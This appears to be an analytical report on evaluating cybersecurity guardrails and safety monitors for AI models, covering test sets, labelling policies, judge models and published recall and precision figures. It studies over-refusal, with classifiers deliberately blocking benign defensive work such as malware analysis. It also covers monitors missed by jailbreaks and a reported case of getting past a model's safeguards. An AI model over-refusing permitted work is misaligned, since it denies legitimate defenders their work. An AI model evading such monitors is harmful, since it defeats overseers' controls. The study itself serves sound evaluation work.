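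OpenAI then selected some prompts from conversations that a classifier had flagged, which is an efficient way to find risky or ambiguous material. It also used clustering, which groups prompts with similar meanings. Clustering relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Testers can draw from every group to include unusual requests as well as the common ones that would dominate a random sample.

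Finally, OpenAI included scenarios based on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The scenarios cover both attack and defence. For instance, an entry on stealing saved passwords could be the basis for a harmful request to steal them and a benign request to detect the theft. ATT&CK helps testers notice techniques they have left out, but it doesn't show which requests are acceptable, because it generally doesn't compare a technique's value to defenders with its value to attackers. The specialists who wrote the content-based framework gave this as a reason for not relying on ATT&CK alone.

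The finished set ranges from legitimate requests to prohibited ones and does not overlap with the training data. It deliberately over-represents difficult cases, so its error rates do not estimate those in live use. Testers can correct for this if they know how they sampled. If a group of prompts makes up 40% of traffic but only 5% of the test set, each of its items should count eight times. Without this correction, a score is useful mainly for comparing models on the same items. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its Production Benchmarks, a separate set of conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It introduced them because an older test had become too easy to show progress.

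This recipe tests whether the main model follows the policy, and OpenAI made other test sets for the monitor. It tested the topic classifier on prompts and answers representative of production traffic, with synthetic labels for whether each concerned cybersecurity. The classifier's threshold was set to catch at least 90% of those that did. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and on borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use, which are much harder to judge.

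### Questions generated from 150 policy documents

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardSet-X*, started from written rules. They wanted to replace the risk categories that each developer invents for itself with ones from official documents, and they automated nearly every step:

1. A software agent searched the web for safety policies and extracted their text. It collected more than 150 documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation.
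2. A language model, GPT-4o, turned the documents into lists of specific prohibitions. It then split compound rules, merged duplicates and grouped the rest, which produced over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories.
3. Models with little or no safety training wrote examples that break a given rule, some openly and some subtly.
4. A model rewrote each unsafe example into a safe one with as few changes as possible, keeping the sensitive subject but reversing the purpose.
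5. The team turned the examples into statements, questions, instructions and conversations, and added altered versions of unsafe items that test resistance to deliberate attack.

The result has more than 100,000 items. Its most useful feature for a security team is the pairing in step 4. Both members of a pair concern the same subject, so a guardrail that flags every mention of malware will catch the unsafe member but also flag the safe one. The variety of formats also matters, because 13 of the 14 guard models with usable scores in the cybersecurity domain had a higher F1 on conversations than on single statements or instructions. A test with only one format could therefore overrate or underrate a guardrail.

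The cybersecurity part relies less on policies than the overall description suggests. Kang and colleagues took attack techniques from ATT&CK, types of malware from a US standards agency and two earlier test sets, and ten representative cases from the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. ATT&CK and CVE describe attacks and flaws but contain no rules for what an assistant may answer. Only the remaining categories, phishing and misuse of code interpreters, are based on guidelines or a usage policy. A guardrail's score on these items therefore measures how well it recognises attack-related requests more than whether it applies a particular operator's rules.

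Many of the unsafe items in the code domain are programs with security flaws, which the team based on two industry lists of common weaknesses. Catching those flaws is a checker's job, and a guardrail built to prevent misuse could reasonably let them through.

For finance and law, the team also had one model, o4-mini, answer the requests, and dropped any refusals. The remaining answers can be used to test output guardrails, but the harmful half includes only requests that o4-mini answered. Kang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

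### The borderline prompts of CyberSecEval 2

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., April 2024) introduced an early set of borderline security questions. Meta's first CyberSecEval, released in December 2023, contained 100 prompts requesting help with each of ten categories of attack from ATT&CK. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Some prompts were also ambiguous, since a request to scan a network for open ports could come from an intruder or the network's own administrator.

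The second version therefore added benign prompts that look malicious, covering many security topics, including defence. Bhatt and colleagues defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. They plotted this rate against the share of attack requests that each model declined, so a model had to do well on both measures. CodeLlama-70B had looked much better than earlier models in its family on the attack prompts alone, but it refused 70% of the benign prompts. Several other models had false refusal rates under 15%.

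Those figures are two and a half years old and describe models that few people still use, but Meta says it kept the false refusal test in both CyberSecEval 3 and CyberSecEval 4. Version 3 added tests of hidden instructions in images, targeted phishing and autonomous attacks. Version 4 mainly added a test of whether models can repair vulnerabilities automatically.

The test needs some adaptation for guardrails because its standard score measures the main model's behaviour. Meta's *MITRE and FRR Benchmarks*, the instructions for running the test, explains that software searches the model's answer for keywords to decide whether it is a refusal. To test an input guardrail, an operator can send it the same prompts and count how many it flags. The share flagged is its false positive rate on difficult benign requests. To test an output guardrail, the operator would also need acceptable answers for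 it to check.

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) object in *CyberDualEval* that the CyberSecEval series usually tests refusals with openly malicious requests and so misses realistic dual-use work. This criticism is fair for the attack prompts but less so for the borderline ones, which only look malicious. A bigger weakness of the borderline set is that all its prompts count as benign, regardless of how much risk an operator will accept.

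CyberDualEval replaces that single label with a scale. It has 430 tasks, each based on a program with a known vulnerability. Each task has three separate phases, in which an agent must find and explain a flaw, then build a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and finally build a working exploit. Saebo and colleagues count every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Three security experts rated the proofs of concept from 1 to 4 by how far a correct answer would take somebody towards a usable attack. An operator can set the cutoff between safe and risky at any point on the scale. In the main results, ratings of 1 and 2 count as safe.

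To check the scale, the researchers asked two models to write exploits with and without a finished proof of concept. One of them, a DeepSeek model, solved 15 of the 27 tasks rated 4 without the proof of concept and 26 with it. On the 24 tasks rated 3, it improved only from 14 to 17. So the ratings reflect how much help an answer gives, at least at the upper end. When requests rated 3 or higher were counted as risky and the rest as safe, five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

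All the tasks in CyberDualEval begin with a vulnerable program. It can therefore help a team that reviews code, but it has no tasks on reading logs or handling an incident.

### How a test set goes bad

The most common problem with a public set is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a guardrail's training data. If a guardrail catches 98% of the attacks it trained on and 70% of new ones, its measured recall will be about 81% on a test where 40% of the attacks were in its training data. HiddenLayer, a security company, argues that public attack sets become less useful for testing as developers train detectors on them.

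Removing a test set from the training data by name can leave copies of its prompts behind, because researchers reuse each other's prompts. Young and Moody note that part of JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents, comes from the earlier RMCBench, and that JailbreakBench includes items from two older sets. Near copies are harder to find. A developer who writes training and test prompts from the same templates, changing only the details, might find no exact duplicates. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a family of guardrails for agents, the developers used different templates and risk scenarios for testing than for training. In another part of CyberSecEval 2, where models had to exploit flawed programs, Bhatt and colleagues generated the programs at random to avoid memorisation. The borderline prompts lack that protection because they are a fixed public file.

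Wording can also reveal the label. A model asked for harmless questions about dangerous subjects tends to add that the question is for a thesis or a training course. If only the benign items contain such phrases, a guardrail can score well by recognising them. *SSP-Bench* (2026) therefore instructs the model generating its borderline questions not to over-explain why a request is legitimate, and to prefer short, direct questions of 8 to 15 words. Kang and colleagues banned words such as "insecure" and "risky" from their descriptions of flawed code. Their paired examples could still have this problem, because the rewriting instructions suggest purposes such as awareness, defence and education, and those words may appear mostly in the safe half.

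A related fault arises when the harmful and benign halves of a test set come from different sources. For the Mozilla.ai comparison of detectors for planted instructions, the testers took the attacks from a dataset of emails and tables, and the benign prompts from a general safety dataset. The test had no benign emails or tables, so a detector that had only learned to flag emails would have looked excellent, and the results don't measure how often the detectors would stop an ordinary email. Testers can easily check for this fault by training a simple classifier on features such as length, layout and single words. If it can separate the two halves, a guardrail may be relying on the same features.

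The mixture of attacks and benign prompts also affected precision in that comparison. One detector, Deepset, caught every attack in both formats, but its precision was 0.64 on emails and 0.78 on tables, only because the table test had twice as many attacks and the same benign prompts.

Keeping only the items that models agree on can make a test set too easy. *SingGuard-NSFA* had seven models vote on each item and kept those with at least four votes for one label. Seven clear votes always produce a majority, so this rule removes only items on which some models gave no clear verdict. Items that split four to three stay in. A rule requiring all seven to agree would remove many more borderline cases, and any guardrail would score better on the remaining items.

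A test is also biased if the guardrail being tested helps to write or choose the items. *Persona Guardrail* used a separate model to write its items, since a guardrail is likely to recognise harmful requests that it wrote itself. Choosing items from the answers a guardrail has flagged biases the test more. Suppose a million answers include 1,000 unsafe ones, and the guardrail flags 10,000 answers, 700 of them unsafe. Its recall is 70%, but testers who collect unsafe examples only from the flagged answers will find just those 700 and measure a recall of 100%.

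Testers have to look for the other 300 unsafe answers among the 990,000 that the guardrail let through. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about three. Scaling up from three gives an estimate of 297 misses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 870, which puts recall between 45% and 92%. Testers can narrow the search with a different detector or by clustering, as long as they record how likely each answer was to be picked and weight the results accordingly.

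Selecting past misses causes the opposite bias. The jailbreaks in OpenAI's set for its reasoning monitor are ones that an earlier version missed, so that version would have a recall of zero on them. Any later version would score at least as well on them, even if it misses attacks that the earlier one caught.

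## Who decides what counts as unsafe?

Before testers can count misses and false blocks, someone has to label each item in the test set as unsafe or acceptable. The labellers follow a written policy, which usually comes from the company that built the guardrail. A different policy can change the guardrail's score even if the guardrail flags the same items.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 requests: 100 for openly criminal work, 200 for high-risk security work such as penetration tests, 300 for lower-risk security work and 400 for everyday IT help. A guardrail flags 95 of the criminal requests, 150 of the high-risk ones, 90 of the lower-risk ones and 5 of the IT questions, 340 in all.

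| What the policy counts as unsafe | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal requests only | 95% | 28% | 27% |
| Criminal and high-risk requests | 82% | 72% | 14% |
| Everything except IT help | 56% | 99% | 1% |

Under the most permissive policy, the guardrail catches nearly everything it should, but almost three quarters of its flags are false blocks. Under the strictest policy, nearly all its flags are correct, but it misses almost half of what it should stop.

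### OpenAI's three levels and Anthropic's four

OpenAI published three risk levels with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Low-risk dual use is legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help somebody carry out an unauthorised attack. High-risk dual use includes complex ways of exploiting flaws, vulnerability research by agents and large-scale scanning, as long as the work doesn't steal data, deploy malware or do damage. Work that does any of these to somebody else's systems is a harmful action. Content can fall outside all three levels. When OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor, it counted high-risk dual use and harmful actions as the positive class.

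Anthropic published four categories for Fable 5 in July 2026:

- Prohibited use helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are writing ransomware, tampering with logs and sabotaging power or water systems.
- High-risk dual use covers the daily work of professional testers, such as penetration testing and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).
- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. It includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
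- Benign use has little or no potential for abuse. Patching, log analysis and security training belong here.

Anthropic intends its classifiers to block the first two categories and allow benign use. It expects to allow many low-risk requests but still blocks what it calls "a large fraction" of them. The classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, so a scam email of this kind that gets past them isn't a miss under this policy.

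The table shows where five ordinary defensive tasks fall in each scheme. OpenAI gives definitions instead of long task lists, so its column is partly inferred from those definitions and from the uses it reserves for verified defenders.

| Task | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the company's own logs for signs of a break-in | Low-risk dual use, or no level | Benign |
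| Working out what a captured malicious program does | High-risk dual use | Benign |
| Finding an unknown flaw in the company's own code | Low-risk, or high-risk if an agent does the research | Low-risk if other widely available models could find it, otherwise high-risk |
| Running an authorised penetration test | High-risk dual use | High-risk dual use |
| Checking whether malware could slip past the company's own antivirus | High-risk dual use | Prohibited |

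Neither scheme is consistently stricter. Anthropic is more permissive about malware analysis, while OpenAI is more permissive about antivirus tests, which it listed among the uses it supports for verified defenders. Anthropic prohibits some techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, including evading detection, because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. A test set labelled under one company's policy would therefore count some correct decisions by the other company's guardrail as errors.

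### Requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin exists because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and users can deliberately mislead them. A request therefore gets through only if it looks very clearly safe.

Whether such a block is an error depends on the tester's rule. Under the four categories, blocking a benign request is an error, and Anthropic itself calls these blocks false positives, but under the company's chosen setting the classifier worked as intended. If the classifier blocks 120 of 1,000 benign requests, and 100 of those blocked are in the safety margin, the false positive rate is 12% under the categories. Leaving out the 100 requests in the margin lowers the rate to 20 out of 900, or 2.2%.

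An operator choosing a guardrail should use the 12% figure. The hospital analyst doesn't get her answer whether or not the block falls within the margin, and because the margin has no published boundary, a company could attribute almost any false block to it. The 2.2% figure is more useful to the developers because it counts only the mistakes they didn't expect and leaves out the false blocks they had accepted.

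A more accurate classifier needs a smaller margin, so it can block fewer harmless requests. In biology, for example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions. The company later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new data. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), these changes cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, and the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Many of the original blocks were therefore avoidable, though the announcement doesn't separate the effect of the new rules from that of retraining.

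The margin also makes misses harder to count. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and described the work as routine defence that its classifiers block only out of caution. The classifiers missed something they were set to block, but the model's answer was arguably acceptable given the likely harm.

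The US government responded to the report by putting export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users until July. The company worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. So Anthropic writes the policy, but outside pressure helped change what gets blocked.

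### How experts agree on a label

People who label borderline items need to know cybersecurity. Security experts labelled every item in the test set for OpenAI's reasoning monitor, and OpenAI reports that the experts cross-calibrated their labels. Cross-calibration usually means that several people judge the same items separately, compare their answers and settle on a common reading of the policy.

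Labellers also need to know which question they are answering: "Does this request violate the usage policy?" or "Should the guardrail stop this request?" The answers can differ, as Anthropic's *Usage Policy* points out that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules. A test set that mixes answers to the two questions will contain contradictory labels.

A raw percentage is a poor measure of agreement when unsafe items are rare. If two experts label 1,000 answers and each marks ten as unsafe, but only five of those are the same, they still agree on 990 answers, or 99%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

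κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if both experts handed out their labels at random, each at their usual rate. Here *p*ₑ is 98.02%, so kappa is only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is a much better description of two people who disagree about two thirds of the answers that at least one of them considers dangerous.

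OpenAI asked red-teamers to find content that its monitor should have blocked but hadn't. They submitted 279 reports. OpenAI counted a report as a miss only if two expert labellers agreed with it, which gave 132 misses. This rule keeps out weak claims, but it also excludes any real miss on which the experts disagreed, so 132 is a cautious count.

When experts disagree about whether an answer is unsafe, testers can ask a third expert to decide, drop the answer or keep it in a separate group. Dropping disputed answers makes the test easier, so it is more informative to calculate the score twice, counting them first as acceptable and then as unsafe. Suppose the experts agree that 200 answers are unsafe and split on another 50, and the guardrail flags 180 of the 200 and 20 of the 50. Its recall is 90% if the disputed answers count as acceptable and 80% if they count as unsafe. If that gap is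 wider than the difference between two guardrails, testers can't tell from the test which one is better.

OpenAI acknowledges that experts may still disagree in grey areas, so better training of labellers won't settle every case. Some of the disagreement comes from the policy itself. For example, its definition of high-risk dual use includes "complex exploitation techniques", and two competent people can disagree about how complex a technique must be to qualify. In such cases, the remedy is to clarify the policy and relabel the affected items.

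High agreement shows that people apply a policy consistently, but the policy may still be bad for defenders. OpenAI asked outside advisers where the safeguards for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, might obstruct legitimate work. The advisers recommended keeping much authorised vulnerability research generally available, as long as it concerns the user's own systems, open-source software or a lab, and produces defensive results such as a tested patch. They thought some more advanced work was too sensitive for general release but important for verified defenders. OpenAI said it was using this advice to refine the boundary, so the final decision remained with the company.

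### Permission is not in the text

An attacker and a penetration tester with a signed contract can type the same request for a way past a login page. A user can mention a contract in the prompt, but the guardrail cannot check the claim from the text alone.

Companies therefore look for evidence outside the conversation. OpenAI limits its Daybreak programme to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and exploit development. Approved users must also have Daybreak switched on for the request.

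Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. An in-house team applying for the middle tier, Red Team Access, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply evidence of its work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

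These checks establish who users are and what work they normally do, but not whether a contract covers a particular request. An approved tester could still target a system the client never agreed to include. OpenAI lists use outside an approved scope among the risks it considered for Astra.

A label therefore has to cover the account as well as the text. In OpenAI's measurements, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Either result could be right, depending on who is asking. Under the stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work that OpenAI normally allows. In the first table of this section, a verified testing team might belong in the top row, an ordinary user in the middle row and a distrusted account near the bottom. A test set should state the account's status for every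 item, and testers should run the same text under each status that the operator uses.

### Model judges as labellers

Experts can't label a million answers, so testers often give a model the policy and have it label the answers. For example, OpenAI had GPT-5.2 Thinking grade the submissions in a red-teaming campaign to find universal jailbreaks.

To check a judge, testers take a sample of items, ask experts to label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compare the two sets of labels. The sample has to include plenty of borderline security questions. Testers should measure separately how often the judge passes an unsafe item and how often it rejects an acceptable one, and they also need to measure how often the experts agree with each other. If two experts agree on 85% of borderline items, a judge that agrees with each of them equally often on those items is about as consistent as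 a third expert would be.

A judge with 99% accuracy can still distort a guardrail's measured scores when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 answers in a log are unsafe. A guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 unsafe answers and 999 acceptable ones. The judge labels every unsafe answer correctly but also labels 1% of the acceptable answers, another 999, as unsafe. The effect on the scores depends on whether the judge and the guardrail make mistakes on the same answers.

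| | Correct labels | Judge's errors fall at random | 500 of the judge's errors are also false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled unsafe | 100 | 1,099 | 1,099 |
| Flagged answers labelled unsafe | 90 | 100 | 590 |
| Measured precision | 8% | 9% | 54% |
| Measured recall | 90% | 9% | 54% |

Random errors by the judge hardly change measured precision, because the judge mislabels only about ten of the guardrail's 999 false blocks. But they make measured recall far too low, because the test counts 999 acceptable answers as unsafe along with the 100 that really are. If the judge shares half of its errors with the guardrail, measured precision is more than six times its true value. Shared errors are plausible because malicious code in an analyst's innocent question might mislead both, and they are more likely if both come from the same base model or were trained on the same labels. On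 a balanced test with 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 acceptable answers, the same judge would mislabel only ten answers and change measured precision or recall by at most about one percentage point.

Subtracting the judge's expected errors is risky because a small mistake in the estimated error rate can greatly change the result. If the true rate is 1% and testers use that figure, they correctly get 100 unsafe answers. If they use 0.9% instead, they get about 200. Measuring the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take roughly 38,000 expert labels on acceptable answers.

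Having experts check only the items that affect the score takes much less work. Relabelling a random 300 of the 1,089 flagged answers would measure precision to within about 3 points. For recall, the experts could check the unflagged answers that the judge considers unsafe. In the random case there are 999 of these, including the guardrail's ten real misses. This check finds all the misses only if the judge doesn't overlook any unsafe answers, so testers should also sample the answers that both the judge and the guardrail passed.

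### When the policy changes

Companies revise their policies often, sometimes while a test is still running. OpenAI's red-teaming results for GPT-5.3-Codex used labels from an earlier version of its policy than the one in force at publication. In its report on Astra, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets all change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores directly with those in older reports. OpenAI also says there that it replaced part of the grading method for a public test of vulnerability discovery because the original grader couldn't reliably trace a flaw to its cause.

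Access rules change too. The 92% completion rate for Astra was measured with Daybreak Blue in September. According to a later OpenAI help page, Astra has standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, and only Daybreak Red reduces its refusals. A Blue customer who repeated the test under those rules would probably get a much lower rate.

Anthropic's rules have also changed over a few months. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described a single level of verified access, which lifted blocks on dual-use work but not on prohibited work. In October, the company replaced it with the three tiers. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, although the July list for Fable 5 had called malware reverse engineering benign. Both statements can be true, since the list describes what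 Anthropic intended to allow and the warning describes what users might experience. But testers need to decide which one to use when they label the hospital analyst's request.

A label can go out of date even if the policy's wording doesn't change. Anthropic's category for finding vulnerabilities depends on what other widely available models can do, so a request that is high-risk today may be low-risk after a competitor's next release. The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that helped an attacker find it just before then would have given them a great advantage. Every scanner now detects the flaw, and Anthropic rates the same help today as no gain.

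Testers can handle these changes by recording the policy version and date beside each label. When the policy changes, they relabel the old items and run both the old and new guardrails on them. Otherwise, they may credit or blame the guardrail for an edit to the policy. For example, if a company stopped counting high-risk dual use as unsafe, the recall of the guardrail in the first table would rise from 82% to 95% and its precision would fall from 72% to 28%, even though its verdicts stayed the same.

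## What scores do guardrails get in published tests?

Published guardrail tests use different items and label them under different policies, so a guardrail with a higher score is not necessarily better. OpenAI's results for its two-tier monitor show how much the choice of items affects the score.

### OpenAI's figures from February 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it gave these scores for the monitor's two stages:

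| Stage | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about cybersecurity | At least 90% | None given |
| Reasoning monitor, on prompts | High-risk dual use and harmful actions | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning monitor, on answers | High-risk dual use and harmful actions | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The reasoning monitor missed about two in nine unsafe prompts and one in nine unsafe answers. Most of its flags were wrong, with about three acceptable answers flagged for every unsafe one it caught. OpenAI also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages, which presumably measures how often the software runs when it should, rather than its accuracy.

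OpenAI does not say what share of the test items was unsafe, so the false positive rate is uncertain. The precision formula still narrows it down. With recall *R*, precision *P* and an unsafe share *b*, the false positive rate is

*F* = *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *b*/(1 − *b*).

For answers, *F* = 2.8 × *b*/(1 − *b*). Because *F* can't exceed 100%, at most 26% of the answers in the test were unsafe. If 10% were unsafe, the monitor flagged about 31% of the acceptable answers, and if 20% were, about 70%. The corresponding rates for prompts are 15% and 33%.

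These rates don't describe ordinary traffic, where they would make a product unusable. OpenAI filled the test with the monitor's past misses, which lower recall, and with borderline dual-use cases, where false positives are most likely. In live use, most security questions are plainly harmless.

Scores can be very different outside a test made up of hard cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of acceptable live answers are borderline, and the monitor flags 30% of those but only 0.1% of the other acceptable answers. Its overall false positive rate is then about 0.7%. If its recall is 90% and one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, its precision is about 11%. The false positive rate is far lower than on hard cases, but precision is less than half of OpenAI's 24.1% because unsafe answers are so rare. Precision on hard cases therefore doesn't estimate live precision or set a lower limit on it.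 Recall on hard cases may be more informative about determined attackers, who keep rewording a request until it resembles the cases that the monitor misses.

OpenAI tested the topic classifier on items that resemble production traffic and the reasoning monitor on hard items, so multiplying the two stages' recall would not give the recall of the whole system.

### What OpenAI has reported since

In its system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), OpenAI no longer gives recall or precision for the cybersecurity monitor. It describes the same two stages in both cards but gives no score for either stage. Both cards contain cybersecurity scores above 0.9, but these measure how often the main model's own behaviour complies with the policy. The same model's score can also change from one card to the next. On production data, GPT-5.4 Thinking scores 0.978 in the March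 card and 0.964 in the April one.

In March, OpenAI also changed what happens after a flag. It stopped rerouting cybersecurity requests to a weaker model and began to block individual messages, but only for customers whose data it does not retain and who had not joined its programme for verified defenders. For other customers, it used the flags to decide on later action against accounts. A monitor with the same recall as in February would therefore have stopped unsafe answers for some customers and only recorded them for others.

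For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI again reported scores for the monitor, this time with both stages working together. An end-to-end score is more useful to an operator because it counts an unsafe answer as missed no matter which stage let it through. But it can't show whether the monitor has improved since February, because OpenAI scored the two stages separately then and used different test items. The Astra set combines borderline production cases, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not appeared in production. OpenAI adds that the reasoning monitor performs about as well as GPT-5.5's did, but the GPT-5.5 card gives no score for it.

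The Astra card also contains completion rates for security work, which are easy to confuse with guardrail scores. Astra completes 7.4% of cyber red-teaming requests with standard safeguards and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue. The difference measures how much work the standard safeguards prevent, but not how much of that work OpenAI wanted to prevent.

The same card includes an outside test that comes closer to scoring a guardrail on both harmful and acceptable requests, although it covers biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra, with its safeguards active, on requests that SecureBio had already sorted into those the system should refuse and those it should answer. The system stopped 82.9% of the first group and allowed 95.3% of the second. GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped 66.2% and allowed 99%. An operator can use these figures to weigh the increase in harmful requests stopped against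 the rise in false blocks from 1% to 4.7%. However, SecureBio counted the guardrail's blocks together with the model's refusals, so the results do not give the guardrail's recall on its own.

GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber are newer models and need their own scores. Astra's results don't automatically apply to them because each model has its own activation classifiers. OpenAI also lists documents for both on *Deployment safety*, the page where it collects its system cards.

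### Why 60% fewer blocks is not a score

Anthropic has mostly described its Fable classifiers by comparing releases. In its July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists what the classifiers should block but gives no recall or precision figures. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that the new model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

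Pogorelec reported that Anthropic's early testing of Fable 5.2 found about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, 40% fewer biology blocks and 55% fewer blocks overall. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, the percentages imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

A block count adds catches and false blocks together. To calculate precision, a tester has to separate them. To calculate recall, the tester also needs the number of misses, which no block count includes. Suppose 100,000 requests include 120 unsafe ones, and the old classifier blocks 1,000 requests. A new classifier could reach 60% fewer blocks in very different ways:

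| | Old classifier | New classifier, if only false blocks fall | New classifier, if catches and false blocks fall equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Catches | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| False blocks | 900 | 300 | 360 |
| Misses | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Precision | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Recall | 83% | 83% | 33% |

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which would rule out the case in the last column. Only a test with unsafe requests can provide evidence for this, because the block count is the same in both cases.

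The number of blocked requests can also fall when the classifier hasn't changed. Approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with looser cybersecurity safeguards. If penetration testers move from Fable to Mythos, Fable will block fewer requests because it receives fewer that trigger a block. Running both classifiers on the same requests avoids this problem.

Finally, the 60% drop is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how often requests were blocked before or are blocked now. A team that had 5% of its requests blocked by Fable 5.1 might now expect 2%, while a team that had 0.5% blocked might expect 0.2%. Even these estimates are uncertain, because the 60% is an average over the chat app, Claude Code and the Cowork assistant, and a security team's requests differ from the average. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks that Anthropic announced in August has the same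 limitations.

Outsiders can measure false blocks by sending questions they know to be harmless. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes such a test, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, with Opus 4.8 as a control. The share of questions that the classifier blocks is its false positive rate, but only for exam questions, which look nothing like the malware that the hospital analyst pastes in. The test includes no unsafe items, so it cannot measure recall. Its results may also soon be out of date, because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

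### Fourteen open guard models on 79,331 prompts

Guard models with downloadable weights are easier to compare because anyone can run them on the same items. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 of them on 79,331 English prompts, of which 54.7% were unsafe. The table shows six of the models, with false positive rates calculated from the other figures.

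| Model | Maker | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | Alibaba | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | NVIDIA | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | Meta | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
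| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Qwen Guard had the highest recall of the 14 models, at 83.97%, but it flagged 46% of the safe prompts. The paper's charts of right and wrong verdicts and its precision figures both give that 46%, but they don't match for some other models, so those false positive rates are less certain. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the charts imply a rate of about 21% instead of 7%.

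None of these scores measures how well a guardrail works in cybersecurity. Harsh and colleagues drew their prompts from four public datasets and sorted them with a US government framework that treats safety and security as separate risks. They kept only the safety prompts, in eight categories such as violence, hate speech and profanity. This removed 132 prompts about cybercrime and other illegal activity from HarmBench, one of the four datasets. A model's recall on the remaining prompts is therefore not evidence that it would recognise a request for ransomware.

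The mix of prompts also gives some skills more weight than others. About 85% of the prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of snippets from web pages, many of them merely rude. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the two sets of requests for harmful help, supply only 257 prompts, or 0.3% of the total. Qwen Guard caught 54.55% of the StrongREJECT prompts, while the four models ranked just below it overall caught all of them. An operator worried about misuse could reasonably prefer any of those four.

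People did not label most of the items either. For the web snippets, Harsh and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score and counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe. When they raised this cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8% and its recall rose from 71.2% to 92.3%, even though none of its verdicts changed. It kept the highest recall at every cutoff, so the order of the leading models is more trustworthy than the percentages.

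Some low scores probably reflect differences in policy. Llama Guard caught 80.7% of the violent prompts but only 12.1% of the profane ones, and its standard list of hazards has no category for profanity. gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the operator writes, so its recall depends on the wording of that policy as well as on the model. Harsh and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no safer, but they tested only 14 models. The weak correlation they found between size and recall (0.21) could easily be chance, so it is little evidence either way.

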